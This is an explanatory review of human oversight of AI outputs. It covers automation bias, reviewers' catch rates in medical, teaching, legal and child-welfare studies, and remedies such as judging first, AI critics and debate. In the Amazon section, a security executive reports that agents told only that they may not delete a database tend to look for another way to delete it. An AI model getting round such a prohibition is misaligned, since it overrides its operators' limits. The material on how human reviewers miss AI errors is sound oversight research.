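Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to get their work done while supervising the agent, and the work leaves little time for supervision. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. People therefore take shortcuts, such as trusting code because it passes its tests.

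Someone who mostly watches an agent loses track of what it has done and why, and is then poorly prepared to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation", in which operators of a more capable system get less practice but are left to handle the unusual situations. Mitchell and colleagues also expect users' skills to decline over a longer period. New users may never acquire the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

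The evidence for these steps varies in strength. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with the claim about repeated approvals, but it covered single sessions and can't show a lasting loss of skill. For evidence of lasting loss, the paper draws on research into other kinds of automation and on early studies of AI use. One of these studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that finding is too indirect to show that engineers become worse at supervising agents.

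Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while its plan is still unfolding. This difference explains why people may find it harder to adapt, but not why they would fail to. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and records would solve the problem, but they worry that tired users won't read the explanations and that a convincing explanation can make people trust an agent too much.

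### Amazon's doubts about repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, expressed similar doubts in an interview with The Register (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). "Humans are not terribly consistent", he said. He expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to do a good job at first, then an acceptable one and soon a poor one. He compares them to a hospital nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but gradually stops after enough false ones.

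According to The Next Web, a technology news site, Amazon instead gives each agent its own identity and logs which employee it was working for. That employee remains responsible for any damage. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. Brandwine has also found that agents behave much better when they are told the reason for a prohibition. An agent told only that it may not delete a database tends to look for another way to delete it.

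This responsibility gives employees a reason to set up an agent carefully, but it doesn't stop a harmful action already under way. That has to be done by the agent's permissions, which Amazon does not regard as foolproof. A scientist at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told Fortune (2026) that agents should try things out in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no damage, so that customers have less to check. Anthropic's engineers agree that sandboxes are safe but point out that each new ability needs configuring and that an agent with access to outside systems is no longer isolated.

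*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) notes that Amazon sells agents, which are worth less to customers if a person has to approve each action. Anthropic has a similar interest, and advertises that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Both companies may still be right, but their interests are a reason to want experiments from researchers who don't sell agents.

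Amazon still uses human review in its own work. After a series of incidents in which it lost orders and revenue, the company added senior-engineer reviews of changes made with AI help, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and blamed it on an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal page. The added reviews are compatible with Brandwine's argument, because a senior engineer makes only one decision about a finished change, while a user answering prompts might make a hundred.

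### Fewer and larger decisions

Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it. An organisation can specify in advance what an agent may do without approval. The agent can then finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so the person can see how they fit. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, adds a short list of actions that always need a person's approval and a second check by a different system.

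The 39% rejection rate for plans fits the idea that people engage more with larger decisions, but the other evidence is less encouraging. Testers who had seen few prompts caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, so fewer prompts alone would not have made them good reviewers. The 50 analysts faced only five main decisions in about an hour, all important to the result, and still mostly followed the agent. Combining decisions can also make each one harder to check. The experts in the hiring-test study instead divided the work into parts.

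A person probably needs to do some of the thinking before the agent offers an answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having users record their own view first, which also leaves a record that others can compare with the final decision. The analysts' behaviour gives this some support. Of those who had taken a side before the agent disagreed, 40% kept to it, whereas analysts went against the agent in only 14% of decisions overall. But those who took a side may have done so only where they already felt sure. The engineer at the bank could list the files and systems the update should affect before reading the agent's plan, and later check the finished changes for anything not on the list.

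## How often reviewers catch wrong outputs

The software testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Reviewers in other experiments caught about a fifth to two-thirds of the wrong outputs they saw. Researchers blame many of the misses on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own judgement or the evidence suggests a different one.

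*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation, like a loan officer who signs a refusal based on the wrong income.

People also reject correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI flagged every severe case. The cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases without the AI and only slightly fewer with it.

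### An AI for heart sounds that gets worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI breaks down. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI system recommending an answer each time. The participants read that the system was 96% accurate, but the researchers set its recommendations to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound waves also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

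A random half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened and gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers expected the second procedure to protect people from bad advice.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, accuracy was 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who judged first. Half of the recordings were abnormal, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

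Participants overrode 58% of the recommendations in the last block. All of those recommendations were wrong, so accuracy there equals the catch rate and there is no false alarm rate to report.

The judge-first group's initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than the group's final answers. Anyone whose initial answer was right in the last block necessarily disagreed with the AI and could only do worse by switching, but many switched anyway. Participants' confidence in their initial answers also fell, even though the accuracy of those answers had not, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

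The trial doesn't support the idea that judging first helps, but it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had only 24 people, and their results varied widely, so the 12-point gap in the last block could be chance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study with the opposite result, in which physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming a view.

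Human review also added errors while the AI was working well. In the first block, the AI alone would have had an error rate of 10%, but with the participants in charge it was almost 19%. They must therefore have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the one wrong recommendation in the block.

Few participants realised that the system was failing. Six of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable when the researchers asked open questions afterwards, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Someone can therefore be reasonably good at catching single wrong outputs and still not notice that a system has broken down.

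The participants worked in a quiet room with only the recordings and a few facts about each patient. In a clinic they could have examined the patient, but they would also have been busier. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness might have lowered accuracy towards the end, though the steady initial answers make this unlikely. A real fault might also develop more slowly and be harder to notice.

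### Faulty advice to physicians trained in using AI

AI errors can still mislead people who have been trained to use AI critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and their usual reference works. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

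Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received the errors. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 and 18 percentage points. These averages understate the effect of faulty advice, because half of the advice the second group received was sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the second group ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. This is a rough estimate, since some cases may have been harder than others.

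The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have alone. It also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

### Planted errors in an AI judge's ratings

The 12 experts in *EduPanel*, all with teaching experience, first scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and recorded how far they agreed with each. Their instructions warned that "the assistant can be wrong", but did not mention that the researchers had altered some of the scores. The analysis covers 26 altered scores, each changed by at least two points.

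The experts caught 44% of the errors overall, with 10% false alarms, and they caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, which turn the lowest possible score into the highest or the reverse. They also caught exaggerated praise more often than exaggerated criticism (51% against 40%).

The experts had already scored the videos, so an expert who spotted an altered score could keep the earlier rating. Their low revision rate therefore does not show that they failed to act on what they noticed. Only about 17% of the revisions in cases with an altered score moved towards the error, which is roughly 11 of the 312 ratings. The 56% of altered scores that the experts missed would matter much more in a workplace where the AI's score stands unless someone objects.

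Real errors may also be harder to catch than these planted ones, because the researchers left out any error that an expert could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Experts may accept a wrong answer because it comes from an AI, or because any existing answer influences them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated these explanations in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one student exercise that had supposedly been marked 5 out of 10, then gave the mark they thought it deserved. A random half read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an algorithm had.

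The mark of 5 was always wrong. A list next to the exercise showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and a 5 was too harsh. The others saw one with a single correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and a 5 was too lenient.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Colleague's mark | Algorithm's mark |
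|---|---|---|
| The 5 was too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| The 5 was too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The AI label increased the distance by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment when the mark was harsh, but made no clear difference when the mark was lenient. The teachers were thus more willing to leave an unfairly low mark unchanged if they thought an algorithm had given it.

The label has a small effect compared with the mark itself. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. Teachers who believed a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.4 points away on average, so they removed only about half of the error, even with the answer key in front of them. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment with chest X-rays, in which wrong advice misled physicians whether it was labeled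 as coming from an AI or from a fellow radiologist.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. Teachers who thought more highly of the grader's ability corrected the harsh mark less, and this could account for most of the effect of the AI label. But the researchers asked about ability after the teachers had given their marks, so some teachers may have been justifying those marks. The label's effect appeared mainly among younger teachers, those with a postgraduate degree and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

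Each teacher marked a single invented exercise, and the marks did not affect a real student. The experiment is therefore better evidence about why people leave errors uncorrected than about how often teachers would do so in their own classrooms.

### How much experience protects a reviewer

Experienced reviewers resist wrong advice better than beginners, but they still accept a good deal of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

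| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists are almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion is right, since they can reach the correct rating by agreeing with it. An employer who judged reviewers by their overall accuracy while the AI was working well would see little reason to prefer the experienced ones.

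*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found an even larger effect of training. The odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among those at the higher level of training. However, the study was small and used written descriptions instead of images. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of the wrong advice they received on mammograms.

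The experiments differ in how often the AI was wrong as well as in how often reviewers overcame its errors.

| Task | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that reviewers overcame |
|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last block | 100% | 58% |
| Written cases, faulty-advice group | 50% | About 62% (estimate) |
| Mammograms, after the first ten | 30% | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
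| Teaching videos | About a quarter | 44% |

The last column mixes slightly different measures. It gives a catch rate for the teaching videos, but the share of final answers that were right for the written cases and the mammograms. This share leaves out reviewers who rejected the AI's answer but then chose another wrong one, and it includes people who reached the right answer without noticing the AI's mistake.

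In all four experiments the AI was wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate. The bank's officer, who sees five wrong drafts in every 100, has much less reason to be suspicious than the reviewers in those experiments did.

### Comparing people with the AI on its own

Reviewers also wrongly change some correct outputs, so to tell whether review helps, researchers must compare the person and the AI together with the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that allowed this comparison.

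They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. In October 2026, the same three researchers published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers experiments with generative AI and has almost no studies in common with the first.

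| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People working with AI did better than people working alone, but on average worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In the 2026 analysis, the comparison with the better of the two uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, so the size of the loss is less certain than it appears from the averages.

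In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, involving people reduced performance by 0.54. In more than 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

In one set of experiments, AI alone was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers help less as AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and reviewers become relatively worse at recognising them.

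The bank can't use these averages to predict what will happen with its own letters, because results varied enormously between experiments and most of the tasks did not resemble a formal review. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* points out that in most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, participants were never told whether their answers were right. So they had little chance to learn where the AI tended to fail, which a loan officer might learn over several years.

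AI agents carried out the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which would reveal frequent mistakes but not rare ones.

### Child-welfare staff and wrong risk scores

The best-known favourable evidence from practice comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that rated the risk to the children in each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled an investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

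A technical fault then made some scores wrong, because certain database queries returned zero instead of details of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores, which let them see how staff had responded to the errors up to December 2017.

Staff opened an investigation in 66% of all cases that the tool had labelled mandatory, but in only 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. They declined the other 43%, although each refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

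Staff did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations into the underrated cases led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of investigations into the other cases. Even when the displayed score for a high-risk case was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate as when the tool labelled the case mandatory.

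De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several explanations. Staff heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still contained the information the tool had lost. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New employees who have always worked with a score might do less well.

As with the heart sounds, staff may have avoided many errors without recognising them. If they based their decisions mainly on the call and the records, they would automatically have departed more often from scores that were missing some of that information. They do not seem to have discovered the fault, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might have if the tool had shown the data behind each score.

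This evidence concerns a numerical score from a decade ago, and a fluent written recommendation may influence reviewers differently. The researchers also measured errors against the score the tool should have calculated, which does not always match the right decision for the child.

Comparable studies need a record of which outputs were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that technical faults like this one are not uncommon, but that organisations rarely disclose them.

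A high override rate does not necessarily mean a high catch rate, as studies of judges show. In a Maryland study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. In research on Kentucky bail decisions, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention. Some of those overrides may have corrected errors, but others probably introduced them.

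### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers are responsible for what they file and can look up whether a cited case exists, yet courts keep finding citations that AI systems invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about such material. The early decisions it lists include *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer had relied on case law made up by ChatGPT.

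The database contained about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal-technology vendor.

The full count includes people who are not lawyers. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counted the US decisions that involve a lawyer:

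| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to October 10 | 361 |

Lawyers were thus involved in roughly 40% of the US cases.

These figures count missed errors that somebody later discovered. They give no catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing, or how many remain unnoticed in the files. The increase could reflect wider use of AI and closer checking by judges and opponents, as well as carelessness by lawyers. Penalties have not stopped the problem. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that one court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

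Some filings pass through several lawyers without anyone removing the false material. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors, and was the only one not fined.

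Finding an error does not guarantee that it will be fixed either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another Delaware dispute, in which the defendants told the court that a brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. The lawyer who filed it admitted using AI without checking the citations and submitted a corrected version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

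### Four causes of a miss

A reviewer may miss an error because they lack information or skill, because errors are too rare to keep them alert, or because they defer to the AI. For example, a bank's model might refuse a self-employed applicant because it misread the accounts, and the officer reviewing the decision might approve the refusal letter.

| Cause | What happens at the bank | Evidence that fits |
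|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The officer sees only the letter, not the accounts | Child-welfare staff, who had the records and often departed from wrong scores |
| Missing skill | The officer has the accounts but can't interpret them | Mammogram experiments; a biology error in *EduPanel* |
| Rare errors | The officer has read hundreds of correct letters and has stopped looking closely | The decline in catch rates among Anthropic's testers, with reservations |
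| Deference | The officer sees the conflict but assumes that the model knows better | Heart sounds; the grading experiment |

The evidence on how missing information affects reviewers is indirect. The child-welfare staff had other sources and used them well, but the county had no comparable group who saw only the score. The local lawyer in Delaware could have looked up the citations but had little time, so lack of time can have the same effect as lack of access.

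*EduPanel* describes a clear case of reviewers lacking the skill to catch an error. One video taught that DNA replicates during the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when it replicates beforehand. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge identified the mistake. The mammogram experiment is harder to interpret, because nobody measured how well the same radiologists read those images without suggestions. The beginners may have been unable to see that a suggestion was wrong, or may have seen it and trusted the AI more than themselves.

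The idea that reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare has the weakest support, although many people take it for granted. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that clinicians' watchfulness is an unreliable safeguard, but their article is a commentary, not an experiment. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, though differences between the testers could explain part of that. In the other experiments, errors were too common to test the idea. At a realistic rate of one error in 100 cases, each reviewer would have to judge 1,200 cases to see 12 errors, the number the radiologists saw.

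Deference has the strongest support, because two experiments largely rule out the other causes. The teachers had the answer key beside the mark, so they didn't need more information or unusual skill. Some participants in the heart-sound trial gave the right answer before the AI persuaded them to abandon it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) likewise found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The faulty-advice trial also fits deference, but the physicians in it may not have known the right diagnosis.

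Deferring to the AI can be reasonable, given what a reviewer has been told about its accuracy. Suppose a physician is right about 75% of heart sounds, believes the AI is right about 96%, and assumes their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the physician should expect the AI to be right 89% of the time. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, as it had in the third block of the trial, it is right in only 25% of disagreements. A physician who still defers is reasoning sensibly from an outdated estimate of the AI's accuracy.

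## What raises or lowers the catch rate

Making reviewers more suspicious of the AI could reduce the misses caused by deference, but it also brings more false alarms. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on ways of presenting AI advice, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. The advice was wrong in less than a third of those trials, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The way the advice was presented affected how often participants followed it, but not how well they could tell right advice from wrong.

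### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An officer who assesses an application before opening the AI's draft has an independent opinion to compare with it, whereas one who reads the draft first may search the file mainly for facts that support it. Forming an opinion first did not protect the participants in the heart-sound trial, but a larger study led from Columbia University is often read as evidence that judging first works.

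Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 laypeople whether photographed moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups, and each person judged 12 images twice. One group answered alone and then again with the AI's suggestion. The other group saw the suggestion from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden.

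Seeing the AI first made no clear difference to the accuracy of the final answers. Among physicians the gap was about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 7 points either way. Deference could still have changed without affecting average accuracy, because following the AI closely helps on the images it gets right (about four in five here) and hurts on the rest. Xu and colleagues therefore also counted "deferential" participants, who gave no correct answer on any image that the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI first raised their share by 8.4 points among laypeople, which could be chance, and by 19 points among physicians who received explanations written by a language model.

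Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors "depends on thinking for themselves first". The evidence for this is thin, because the study divided the physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation. With about 19 physicians in each, 19 percentage points is roughly four people. The measure of deference is also crude, because the physicians ranked the right disease first only 11.5% of the time without AI. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would have about a 75% chance of not ranking the right disease first on any of the two or three images the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential.

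Judging a question before seeing the AI's answer may do little for people who don't know enough to form a real judgement. In the second of two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first stated how likely they thought each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

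The freelancers became even more confident in the AI's answer after their research, including when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, whom the researchers offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The likely cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may become more confident in its conclusion.

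Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73%, about the same as those who had seen one. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests the AI's answer added little to what people could find for themselves.

Judging first also takes a lot of the officer's time, because the officer has to assess every application in full and the AI's draft saves only the writing. Zewe's MIT report on the dermatology study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a variation in which the physician gives a diagnosis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. The AI would then offer possibilities instead of a verdict, but the study did not test this variation.

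### Warnings about a particular answer

A general reminder that the AI makes mistakes doesn't identify which outputs to doubt. The experts in *EduPanel* had read one and still missed 56% of the altered scores. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific warning. Seventy-two physicians, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

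A randomly chosen group of physicians also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their general expectations. The other was an accuracy rating for the recommendation in each case, shown with a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the difference on those cases was about 15 points. In an earlier trial with a similar design, faulty advice lowered scores by about 14 points on average, so the cues may recover about half of that loss. This comparison is loose because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

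The score measures the quality of the physicians' reasoning, so it is not a catch rate. A physician who saw a warning colour might have written a more careful answer without finding the fault. The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

If all three rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a reassuring colour beside a wrong recommendation and may be less likely to question it than if there were no colour. Errors that researchers plant may be easier for other models to detect than the ones ChatGPT makes by itself.

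### AI critics

The traffic light is a simple form of AI critic, a model that assesses another model's output to help a human reviewer. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2024 for finding bugs in AI-written code. According to Shi and colleagues, individual reviewers did better with CriticGPT than without it, but a person and the critic together did not outperform the model alone.

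Later experiments have tried debate between critics, in which two AI models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Shi and colleagues conclude from this research that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, for example, when only they have read the text in question.

The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* tested a short version. Its 192 participants each answered four hard two-choice questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. GPT-3.5 got three of the four right when asked directly. Half of the participants first read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers.

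| | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the AI | 55% |
| Participants after talking to the AI | 69% |
| Participants who also read both arguments | 73% |
| AI alone | 75% |

The 4-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance. But participants who had read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer and were clearly more accurate on the questions it got wrong. The researchers had not planned the comparison on those questions, so it needs repeating. It is still one of the few signs of a remedy that raises the catch rate without an obvious drawback, since accuracy did not fall on the questions the AI got right.

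A critic can also suggest what to check. In the second experiment, half the freelancers received a list of AI-written research questions to help them verify GPT-4's answer. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the others. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions useful, so the list may have misdirected people and used up their time.

*Confirmation bias* also casts doubt on an encouraging early result from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which people who chatted with an AI model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Its reanalysis of the factual questions found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. This strategy involves no real checking, and it works only while people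 know things that the model doesn't.

*Confirmation bias* reported in 2025 that there was no known published experiment in which human judges did better with a method like debate than by reading a leading model's own answer and reasons. The trial by Qazi and colleagues is a partial exception, because its control group saw ChatGPT's recommendations without a critic and did worse.

### Help with finding the evidence

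An AI assistant can also help a reviewer by finding the relevant pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built one for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A court can issue a default judgment against a defendant who does not respond to a lawsuit, and only 6% of defendants in that court's debt collection cases respond. Because nobody contests the claim in a default case, court staff have to check whether the company collecting the debt has met the legal requirements. The filings are about 55 pages per case.

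For each requirement, the assistant retrieves the most relevant pages, and a language model copies out the quotes and tables that relate to the question. Software then looks for each quote in the original files and discards any it can't find. Finally, the model writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining quotes. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the original page.

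In the test, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then each reviewed 12 cases, with at most 10 minutes per case. A randomly chosen group had the assistant. On average, the assistant raised accuracy on a requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time by 26%. It cut the time by between 24% and 34% on five of the seven requirements. The table covers the five requirements for which some cases had defects.

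| Requirement | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with AI | Catch rate, alone | Catch rate, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the legal time limit | 78% | 88% | 91% | 97% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 79% | 86% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 68% | 63% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 61% | 94% |

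Across all seven requirements, these results imply a catch rate of about 75% without the assistant and 84% with it. The false alarm rate fell from about 11% to 6%. The students became better at telling good filings from bad ones, because if they had only become more or less suspicious, both rates would have moved in the same direction.

About nine-tenths of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Students working alone often marked a requirement as unmet when it had been met, probably because they hadn't found the relevant page, and the assistant found it for them. The higher catch rate is less certain because it comes from eight extra catches among 89 defects, and six of the eight concern one requirement, that the amount requested match the complaint.

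Students with the assistant were about one point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes, but students working without it got slightly more of those items right. Students with the assistant therefore still deferred to it somewhat, even though they had citations to check.

### Errors that people could correct, and what happens when AI helps them

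Shi and colleagues measured how many AI errors people could correct in principle, and how AI assistance changes that number. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items were about whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, others about whether a household robot should refuse a task, and others about facts or cultures. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

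The study defines two quantities. The *opportunity* is the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong. The *risk* is the share on which people are wrong and the AI is right. An ideal router would pick the correct answer whenever either side had it, so its accuracy is

**AI's accuracy + opportunity**

Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and unaided committees on 62.5%. The committees were right and Claude wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), while Claude was right and the committees wrong on 15.5% (the risk). An ideal router, which picks the correct source whenever there is one, would reach 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. Its gain over the better source is always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. If people and the AI failed on exactly the same items, both would be zero and the router would gain nothing.

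In one form of assistance, Sonnet offered three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, without the model's confidence, so that raters would not simply take the top one. The committees' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but the types of item they got right changed considerably.

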